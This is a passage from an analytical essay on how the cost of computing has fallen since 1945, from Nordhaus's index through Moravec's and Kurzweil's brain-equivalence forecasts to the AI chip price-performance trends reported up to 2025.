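| Average since 1945 | 45% | 1.5 years | 36% |

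The cost of computing was already falling fast two decades before Moore made his forecast, so Moore's law cannot have started the trend. Cost and component counts did not move together afterwards either. According to Moore, the number of components on the most complex chips doubled every year until 1975, yet the cost of computing fell most slowly in the 1970s. Nordhaus found no explanation for the slowdown and could not date it with confidence, because a second method of dividing up the period showed a slowdown in the 1960s as well as the 1970s.

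Progress in computing sped up around 1985, although components were doubling only every two years or so. Nordhaus finds that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. He seems to have assumed a doubling every 18 months, and the gap is nearly 30 points when measured against the two-year doubling that Moore forecast. A forecaster who inferred computing costs from transistor counts alone could be badly wrong for a decade or more.

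Nordhaus's abstract says that performance has improved since manual computing by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, while the text gives a range of 2 trillion to 73 trillion. The highest figure compares the cost of computing with wages. The difference between the ranges is small and unimportant, but the article also gives inconsistent figures for the gain per inflation-adjusted dollar, with a factor of 7 trillion in the results and about 2 trillion in the conclusions.

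Small differences in the annual growth rate can produce gaps of this size. At 45 per cent a year, computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 830 billion in 61 years. At 37 per cent until 1980 and 64 per cent from then until 2006, it grows by a factor of seven trillion, although the average rate is only 3.5 percentage points higher. The total is therefore a weak guide to anything finer than an order of magnitude.

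Official price indexes show a much slower decline. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that computer prices fell by 23 per cent a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, in the same logarithmic terms, and academic studies find 35 to 40 per cent. Nordhaus's index falls by 50 to 58 per cent. He gives two reasons for the difference. The one that probably matters more is that the official indexes price the parts of a computer and do not directly measure its speed. The other is that a computer includes many things besides its processor. In late 2005 Intel charged $218 for a Pentium 4, and a Dell computer built around it cost $809. He estimates, however, that removing the extras would change the annual price decline by only about three points.

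Nordhaus's index may somewhat overstate growth. It shows performance per dollar improving by 62 per cent a year from 1992 to 2002, against 52 per cent on WorldBench, a set of tests that use everyday office software. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* warns that the figures in his earlier draft appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, and does not explain why. If the figures for every machine are off by the same factor, the growth rates are unaffected, but nobody seems to have shown that they are.

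The speed of the fastest supercomputer has grown at about the same rate as that of smaller computers. It rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, or 63 per cent a year in the logarithmic terms Nordhaus usually uses. Nordhaus gives the growth as 87 per cent a year and says that it is faster than for smaller computers, but he is comparing a compound rate with logarithmic ones.

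The total amount of computing in the economy rose only a little faster than price-performance. Nordhaus estimates that computing power per hour worked in the United States grew from one unit in the middle of the twentieth century to about 10¹² units in 2005, doubling roughly every 1.4 years. Most of that increase came from cheaper computing. A smaller part came from the growing share of the country's capital that went into computers and office equipment, which rose from 0.1 per cent in 1945 to 2.3 per cent in 2000.

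### Whether growth was faster than exponential

The acceleration in Nordhaus's figures raises the possibility that computing improves faster than any fixed exponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, by Béla Nagy and colleagues, found this pattern in all six of its series, which cover storage, transmission and calculation, each in absolute terms and per dollar. The calculation series run from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. The team kept only record-setting devices, so that gaps in the data on ordinary machines would not matter.

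Their main model has a parameter, λ, that controls how the growth rate changes:

log *y*(*t*) = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + β*t*))

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, and α and β set the level and pace of growth. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks each year by 0.69 times the size of λ. With λ at −0.1, for example, the doubling time would fall by about 3.5 years over half a century. The model also allowed errors close together in time to be related, which a simple straight-line fit does not.

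The best estimate of λ was negative every time. Taken literally, this means that the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite on a particular date. That is physically impossible, so growth of this form must eventually stop. The estimated dates were also too uncertain to be useful.

The team also fitted a much less dramatic pattern, two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. On a score that penalises extra parameters, it did better than steady acceleration in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to decide between them. Kurzweil's proposal, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, scored worse than the main model in four of the six, again by small margins. All these curves stay close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards.

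A single break in the growth rate is plausible, at least for calculation speed, because Nordhaus independently found one around 1944. Nagy and colleagues object that a model with two trends gives no reason to rule out a third, and they expect it to predict poorly. That is a fair objection to using the model for forecasts, but it doesn't make steady acceleration more likely. A series that begins with mechanical calculators will look superexponential even if the growth rate rose only once, when electronics arrived. The test therefore does not show whether growth was still speeding up after 1945, and the slow growth Nordhaus found in the 1970s suggests that any acceleration was uneven.

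Several of the same researchers later compared two explanations of falling costs across many technologies. In their generalised version of Moore's law, costs fall over time, while in Wright's law they fall as producers gain experience, measured by how much they have made so far. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports that the two fit past data equally well. They are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially, as chip production did for decades. Their forecasts would differ if production slowed, because under Wright's law costs would fall more slowly.

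## Early forecasts of machine intelligence from the computing curve, 1988 to 2005

By the late 1980s computing had been getting cheaper for so long that a few writers used the trend to predict when machines would match the human brain. The calculation needs an estimate of the brain's computing power, a budget for the machine, and a growth rate for computing power per dollar. Suppose the budget buys a speed *P* today, the brain's speed is *B*, and price-performance doubles every *D* years. The machine catches up with the brain after

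*D* × log₂(*B* ÷ *P*) years.

Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, *B*, even a large error in *B* has a limited effect. A hundredfold increase in *B* adds 6.6 doublings, which delays the date by 6.6 years if computing power per dollar doubles every year and by 13 years if it doubles every two. A hundredfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by the same amount. An error in the doubling time, *D*, is more serious because it changes the entire wait proportionally.

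### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec, the roboticist whose machine ratings Nordhaus used, started making such estimates in the early 1970s. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first counted switching operations in the brain and arrived at about 10¹² a second. AI researchers' computers then ran about a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), so his colleagues found the figure horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, argued that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

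Moravec's later estimates start from the retina, where he could compare nerve tissue with robot vision programs that do a similar job:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
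3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is by far the weakest. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but neither method is evidence that the rest of the brain computes the way the retina does. The estimate also allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that efficient programs could imitate groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each cell.

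Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and could have explained a tenth or a hundredth just as easily.

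Moravec chose a budget of $1,000 because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person can do. His *Rise of the Robots* mentions a new Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000 in 1999. Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 would take 18.3 more doublings, which would end in 2017 if each took a year, 2026 if each took 18 months, and 2035 if each took two years. Moravec believed that the doubling time had fallen to 12 months by the late 1990s, but he settled on the 2020s. This date was for the hardware, and he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by about 2050.

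Moravec's own revisions show how little his estimate of the brain's computing power affected the date he forecast. In 1988 he forecast 10¹³ operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 he forecast 10¹⁴ in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The later target requires a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but the date barely moved because new data had persuaded him that costs were falling faster. He pushed the date back later, when he thought that progress had slowed. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 he expected computers to take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap with the brain. She knew of no evidence for the slowdown, which he dated from 1990. Yet a month earlier AI Impacts, the project she wrote for, had reported that price-performance was improving only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, much more slowly than its quarter-century average.

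### Kurzweil's estimate and the law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He called this estimate conservatively high. With a constant doubling time of 18 months, it would put his forecast date more than eleven years after Moravec's, but he did not expect the doubling time to stay constant.

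Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each generation of a technology provides better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. When one nears its limit, engineers move to another and growth continues. Kurzweil identified five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits on flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. Animal populations stop growing when their food runs out, but he argued that computing would not approach its physical limits in this century.

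He also claimed that the growth rate itself rises. By his reckoning, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. His explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assume that computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*. If knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, then d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate *g*, the equation becomes

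d*W*/d*t* = *c* e^(*gt*) *W*, with the solution *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay is different. As written, it grows like a constant raised to the power *t*², so its growth rate rises only in a straight line.)

The assumption that twice the computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast is questionable, because discoveries may get harder as the easy ones are used up. If doubling the computing power less than doubles the pace of discovery, then with constant spending *W* grows only as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

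Kurzweil got his dates from a curve that he fitted to twentieth-century machines:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. It reaches 16.3, the level needed to match the brain, late in 2023, and his published date is also 2023. Lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 100 moves the date to 2017, and raising it by the same factor moves it to 2029, in line with his remark that a factor of 100 changes the date by about six years. The computing power of ten billion brains would cost $1,000 in 2049.

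Later estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much more than a factor of 100. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, and Ajeya Cotra used his report in her forecasting model that year. His best guess for matching what the brain does was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and his high-end estimate was 10²² FLOP/s. He found that a $10,000 computer could already do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the same price per operation, a machine that met the high-end estimate would have cost about a trillion dollars.

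The table gives the year in which $1,000 would buy a brain's computing power. Every column starts from Kurzweil's figure of 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Kurzweil's accelerating curve | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10¹⁴ | 2016 | 2022 | 2030 |
| Carlsmith's best guess, 10¹⁵ | 2019 | 2027 | 2037 |
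| Kurzweil, 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Carlsmith's high end, 10²² | 2039 | 2062 | 2083 |

With Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, the choice of growth rate moves the forecast date by 22 years. Raising the brain estimate from Moravec's figure to Carlsmith's high end moves the date by a similar amount, 23 years, on Kurzweil's accelerating curve.

### The dates for human-level AI and the singularity

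In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. Kurzweil has a bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than most versions of the test use. He also predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when change would become so rapid and profound that people could not follow it without merging with their machines.

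The 2045 date also comes from the price of hardware. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending $10¹² a year on computing. A year's purchases would then total 10²⁶ calculations a second, equal to ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each, the rounded figure he used in the book. By the mid-2040s, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so the machines built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

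Kurzweil does not explain why a billion is the right multiple. On his curve, a million would have brought the date forward by about seven years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) objects that he treats the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Even if his trend had held exactly, it would have shown only how much hardware people could buy in 2045.

### The updated chart

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates and extended the chart to 2023. In a talk that year, *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, he described the chart's growth as a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. The chart starts in 1939 at 0.000007 calculations a second per dollar and ends with a Google chip at 130 billion, a gain of about 19 quadrillion times. A gain near 75 quadrillion requires the newer Nvidia chip he mentioned, at half a trillion. An interview on Science Friday pairs the larger gain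 with an endpoint of 135 billion, which is too low to produce it, while in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* he gives 20 quadrillion. The two gains differ by only two doublings out of more than fifty, and either means that price-performance doubled about every 18 months for more than eight decades.

A more serious problem is that the new chart does not support the accelerating growth that the law predicts. The book calls the trend "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant growth rate. In 2001 Kurzweil had stressed that his data curved upwards on such a scale. According to the book, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, a doubling about every 16 months. His 2001 formula predicts a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period.

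In 2023, the Google chip provided 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second per $1,000, about 150 times less than the 2 × 10¹⁶ he had forecast. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two. About half of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the acceleration he assumed. If growth had continued at the formula's rate for 2000, $1,000 would have bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 2023, still ten times the chip's figure.

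Even this comparison is too favourable to the forecast, because the later points are AI chips, which reach their top speeds on the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks and cannot replace the general-purpose computers earlier in the series. Kurzweil can fairly reply that AI needs this kind of arithmetic. He also anticipated the change, since in his projections after 2000 he assumed neural-network calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. It is unclear how he included that factor, because the formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines gives his published dates without it. If he did include it, the hardware fell short of his forecast even though it was specialised.

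The choice of machines is a similar problem. The 2001 chart showed 49 "famous" calculators and computers, while the 2024 chart shows only the best price-performance achieved at each date. Charting only the best machines is a reasonable way to measure what was technically possible, but it exaggerates what a typical buyer got. Nordhaus's larger collection shows costs falling faster after 1980 than before, but it is not fully independent evidence because he and Kurzweil both used Moravec's data.

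The evidence for the five-technology pattern is weaker than it looks. Two of the five, electromechanical calculators and relays, belong mostly to the years before 1945, when Nordhaus found little steady progress. The 2024 chart leaves out most of that period by starting in 1939, which Kurzweil justifies on grounds of comparability. The remaining transitions are from tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits. Progress in tubes does not seem to have slowed before transistors replaced them, at least in energy efficiency, which Koomey and colleagues found doubled every 1.35 years until 1958. Growth continued through both transitions, but that does not show that a slowdown in one technology reliably leads to the next.

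Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, disputes the 2005 book's broader claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially, citing trends that are not exponential.

### How forecast error grows

Technology trends are predictable enough for analysts to measure how quickly forecasts of them go wrong. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this on historical data for 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it changes by a typical amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks persist, so a bad year leaves every later cost higher than it would otherwise have been.

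A forecast made this way has two sources of error. Future shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has only estimated the drift from a limited number of past years. If the shocks in different years are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*, the expected squared error for a forecast τ years ahead, from a trend fitted to *m* years of data, is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from the new shocks and the second from the error in the drift. The second term is larger when the forecast covers a longer period than the data used to fit the trend. With annual shocks of 0.2 in natural logarithms, roughly 20 per cent, and a trend fitted to 20 years of data, the typical error is a factor of 2.2 ten years ahead and a factor of nine 40 years ahead. If price-performance grows by 57 per cent a year, which is Nordhaus's average converted from logarithmic terms, a factor of nine equals about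 five years of growth. Farmer and Lafond also allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be related, which can make the errors larger.

Other studies of past forecasts are broadly consistent with this. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) cites one in which the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the logarithmic error reaches one after 40 years, which means the forecast is off by a factor of 2.7 if the logarithms are natural, or ten if they are base 10. Checking one method against another also gives forecasters little reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on accumulated production, and in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

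These results favour forecasts like Moravec's, which assume a doubling time and give the answer to the nearest decade. They give less support to Kurzweil's, because the random walk has a fixed drift, while the growth rate in his curve rises. His method also requires an estimate of how fast the growth rate is rising, and any error in that estimate produces a forecast error that grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

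### Hardware without software

A computer as fast as a brain would not work as a mind unless someone knew how to program it. In his essay, Kurzweil calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he describes the software as the more controversial part of his forecast. Slow progress gave long-time AI researchers a practical reason for doubt. After half a century of work, computers had barely reached the level of insects on Moravec's own scale, and many of his colleagues thought matching people would take centuries.

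Moravec replied that AI had hardly had a chance to benefit from faster computers. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but research groups used the gain to buy cheaper machines for more people, and individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to succeed at tasks they had long failed at. Text-reading programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-built descriptions of letter shapes, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This is good evidence that slow machines had held back some of the work, but it doesn't show that faster hardware was enough, since programmers were learning too. In chess, by Moravec's account, progress took a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences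 that machines could explore.

Kurzweil replied in 2001 that engineers could copy the software from the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail, eventually with blood-cell-sized robots in its capillaries, which he thought would be viable by 2030. By 2024 he had a better argument from history. He recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him in 1964 that adding more layers would overcome its weaknesses. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s. By his count, the price-performance of computing improved 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. Researchers had this basic idea decades before they had the hardware. But developers trained the networks on huge collections of examples and did not need the detailed brain scans that Kurzweil had expected to supply the design.

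Faster hardware might also improve ability less than the argument assumes. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) tentatively suggests that most problems may come to resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponentially more computation. Exponential growth in computing would then produce only steady growth in ability, and the year when a machine matches the brain's speed need not be special.

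### The predictions that have come due

The table compares the hardware forecasts that gave dates with later figures. It treats instructions, calculations and floating-point operations as equivalent, which is accurate to within about a factor of ten at best.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations a second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Met. Carlsmith's figure for 2020 is about 10¹⁴. |
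| Moravec, 1998: the largest supercomputers exceed 10¹⁴ by about 2008 | Met. The fastest reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in November 2006. |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 before 2030 | Met by 2023 on Kurzweil's data, though by an AI chip and not the home computer he had in mind. |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 around 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 150. |

Kurzweil also expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2010. This would have required the 2006 record to grow about 70-fold in four years, but at the growth rate of the previous thirteen years it would have grown only 12-fold. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche includes computers being able to simulate an entire human brain by 2025, which nobody has done.

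Kurzweil's general technology forecasts have had mixed results. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that volunteers from the online forum LessWrong graded 172 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009. They judged 42 per cent true, 46 per cent false and the rest too vague to assess. Of 105 predictions for 2019, 24 per cent were accurate and 67 per cent were false. Many of the predictions that failed for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed.

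The Turing test prediction is not due until 2029. Kurzweil says that when he made it, hundreds of AI scientists at a Stanford conference thought the goal was a century away, and that many now expect it within a few years. If he turns out to be right, it will be hard to credit his calculation. In the 2024 talk he said he had assumed that AGI would need about a trillion calculations a second, a 20,000th of the brain estimate in his 2001 essay. On his own chart, $1,000 bought that much around 2014. (He may have meant a trillion per dollar, which his chart has not quite reached.)

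Moravec's hardware forecasts held up better than Kurzweil's, mainly because he set a lower target, but he was wrong about how much developers would spend. He thought supercomputers were too valuable to use for imitating people and expected AI to arrive only when its hardware cost about $1,000. Yet the same 1998 paper predicts that big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from large sets of examples, and that makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. Developers now work in much this way, and they are willing to spend far more than $20 million on the computers that do the learning.

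## Slower processors and specialised chips, 2004 to 2026

When Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, manufacturers had just lost one of their main ways of making ordinary processors faster. They could still fit more transistors onto a chip, but the chip would overheat if they also kept raising its clock speed. Computation on ordinary processors kept getting cheaper, though much more slowly. Most of the later gains that matter for AI came from chips designed for one kind of arithmetic.

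### Why Dennard scaling failed

Under Dennard scaling, manufacturers had to lower the supply voltage every time they shrank the transistor. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold. If the supply voltage isn't well above that threshold, the transistor switches slowly, so engineers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage.

But a transistor never switches off completely. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier, and this leakage current uses power even when the transistor is idle. At room temperature, leakage can rise as much as tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage. One generation of Dennard scaling would cut a threshold of 0.4 volts by a factor of 1.4, to 0.29 volts, and leakage could rise by a factor of up to 80. Early transistors leaked so little that such increases did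 no harm, but by the early 2000s leakage made up a large part of a processor's power use. Making the transistor smaller does not help, because the effect depends on the temperature and the charge of the electron.

The insulating layer under the gate also leaked. By 2004 it was about five atoms thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. Manufacturers later reduced this leakage with better insulating materials, but they had no similar remedy for the threshold voltage.

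Once voltage stopped falling, heat limited chip performance. At a fixed voltage, heat per unit of area doubles with each generation if the chip also runs 1.4 times as fast. Even at the old speed, it rises by a factor of 1.4, because the same area holds twice as many transistors and the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4. Manufacturers could avoid this increase only by leaving some transistors idle.

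Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's 4004 ran at 0.74 million cycles a second in 1971 and its fastest Pentium 4 at 3.8 billion in 2004, a 5,000-fold increase in 33 years. Two decades later the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion, and only in short bursts.

### What more cores could recover

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This saves power because the power a core uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Two cores at 80 per cent of full speed and 80 per cent of full voltage use about as much power as one core at full speed (2 × 0.8 × 0.8² = 1.02), yet together they can do 1.6 times as much work.

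They can do so only if the work divides into parts that run at the same time. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula for the limit. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel on *n* cores, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*].

When 90 per cent of a job can run in parallel, 16 cores make it run 6.4 times as fast, and 100 cores make it run 9.2 times as fast. No number of cores can make it run more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. Cores also usually share memory, which slows them further.

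The SPEC benchmarks show the effect because they measure both how quickly a computer finishes a single task (speed) and how many tasks it completes in a given time (rate). Coyle and Hampton found that speed scores improved more slowly after about 2005, while rate scores kept improving at their earlier pace until about 2015. Adding cores therefore gave people running many separate tasks another decade of progress, but did much less to speed up a single long calculation.

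### The cost of computation after Nordhaus

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 by matching SPEC scores with processor prices. They used four tests, which gave speed and rate scores for both integer and floating-point arithmetic. They let the trend change in 2005, just after Dennard scaling ended, and again in 2015. For GPUs, they used Epoch AI's data on the 32-bit FLOP/s of 470 chips from 2006 onwards.

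The table converts their base-10 rates to the natural-logarithm rates that Nordhaus used. A negative number means that computation became more expensive.

| Annual fall in the cost of computation | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 59% | 25% | 12% |
| Integer, speed | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| Floating point, rate | 60% | 24% | 10% |
| Floating point, speed | 36% | 19% | −14% |
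| Average of the four | 45% | 21% | 3% |
| Average without floating-point speed | 48% | 21% | 9% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 33% | 19% |

Nordhaus's average since 1945 was also 45 per cent, and his rate after 1980 was 64 per cent. The comparison is rough because he priced whole computers and the prices here are for processors alone, but the slowdown is too large for that difference to explain. At the average rates in the table, the cost of computation halved every year and a half until 2005 and every 3.4 years in the following decade. After 2015 it would have taken more than 21 years to halve.

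That last figure depends heavily on the floating-point speed test, the only one in which costs rose. Without it, the halving time after 2015 is 7.7 years, while the averages for the earlier periods barely change. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of processors that are good at floating-point work, and that shortages during the pandemic may have raised it further. Buyers of server chips may also be paying for many cores that a single task can't fully use. In either case, the average of 3 per cent is a poor summary of how ordinary processors improved, and 9 or 10 per cent is probably closer.

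According to the paper's abstract, the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". This is true of performance on the rate tests but not of the cost estimates. The average rate of decline in cost more than halved after 2005, and the slowdown was statistically significant in three of the four tests.

The prices are imperfect. Some come from Amazon and eBay listings and others from volunteers, and SPEC mostly tests servers. The confidence intervals are also fairly wide, and those for integer speed after 2015 include zero decline.

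Growth in GPU performance per dollar also slowed after 2015, from 39 to 21 per cent a year (33 to 19 per cent if compounded continuously). In that period, GPUs appear to have improved almost six times as fast as ordinary processors if all four tests are counted, but only about twice as fast if floating-point speed is left out, which still makes a large difference over a decade.

The rate at which computing as a whole became cheaper depends on how much of it moved to GPUs. Nobody had measured this, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs did 1 per cent of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10 per cent a year, the combined cost fell by 4 per cent a year after 2015. If their share grew by 30 per cent a year, reaching about half by the end of the period, the cost fell by 19 per cent a year. Using the share of GPUs among the 500 fastest supercomputers gives an annual fall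 of 14 per cent. Data on specialised chips alone are more useful for forecasting AI, since AI developers do almost none of their training on ordinary processors.

### How AI chips kept improving

A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To find one entry in the result, a chip takes a row from one table and a column from the other, multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the products. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. None of the million results depends on another, so Amdahl's limit hardly matters and the chip can work on thousands of them at once. The chip also uses each number 1,000 times, so it can fetch data from memory less often.

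Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, which means doing the same calculation for many pixels. An ordinary processor devotes much of its area to circuits that fetch, reorder and predict instructions so that a single task runs quickly. A GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at once, which leaves more room for arithmetic circuits. AI researchers began to use GPUs widely around 2010.

Later chips included units that only multiply matrices. Google built its tensor processing units (TPUs) around such a unit, and Nvidia added smaller ones to its GPUs in 2017. Each of Nvidia's original units could multiply two four-by-four matrices, which takes 64 multiplications, in a single step. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

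Memory has improved more slowly. The same analysis found that chip performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the amount of data the chip can read or write per second) took about four years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years, but bandwidth grows only fivefold. Designers have reduced the problem by stacking memory chips beside the processor and building faster links between processors. Shorter numbers also help, because the chip has less data to move.

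### Counting operations on shorter numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit one to about three. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Shorter numbers need much smaller multiplier circuits, because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, much like long multiplication on paper. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, which makes 576 pairs of digits to combine, compared with 121 for the 16-bit format, which has 11.

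Neural networks tolerate this loss of accuracy well because each result is a sum of many products, so rounding errors partly cancel. Developers can also use more bits per number for the most sensitive steps.

Counting all operations equally, regardless of how many bits are in the numbers they use, makes growth look faster than it is. Epoch AI avoids this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, or 49 per cent a year over nine years.

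Counting a 4-bit operation on the GB300 as equal to a 32-bit operation on the P100 makes the gain eight times as large, because the numbers are an eighth as long. The gain is then roughly 300-fold, or 88 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of that growth comes from shortening the numbers.

The extra gain from using shorter numbers helps developers whose models work just as well with 4-bit numbers, but not weather forecasters who need 32 bits. This gain can't continue for long, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a single bit is left.

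Our World in Data, like Coyle and Hampton, compares all chips at 32-bit precision. This keeps the series consistent, but it leaves out the gain from switching to shorter numbers and much of the benefit of matrix units. Coyle and Hampton defend the choice by noting that price-performance follows similar trends at different precisions. That is reasonable for measuring progress within one format, but their GPU figures are probably too low for AI.

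### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI currently estimates growth of 49 per cent a year for AI chips since 2023. In Nordhaus's logarithmic terms, this is 40 per cent a year, slightly below his average since 1945.

The improvement was uneven, and most of it followed the move in late 2024 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The performance per dollar of chips bought rose 23 per cent from 2023 to 2024 and 91 per cent from 2024 to 2025.

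Nearly all the gain came from new chip models. Between the beginning of 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance a dollar bought on Nvidia's H100 and H200 rose by only about 25 per cent, because of modest price cuts and inflation. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as one spent on an H100. By then Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, accounted for 79 per cent of the spending in the data.

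The growth rate depends on how it is calculated, because the series includes only one change of chip generation. Epoch AI's figures rise from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. The endpoints imply growth of 40 per cent a year, while a line fitted through all twelve quarters gives 49 per cent.

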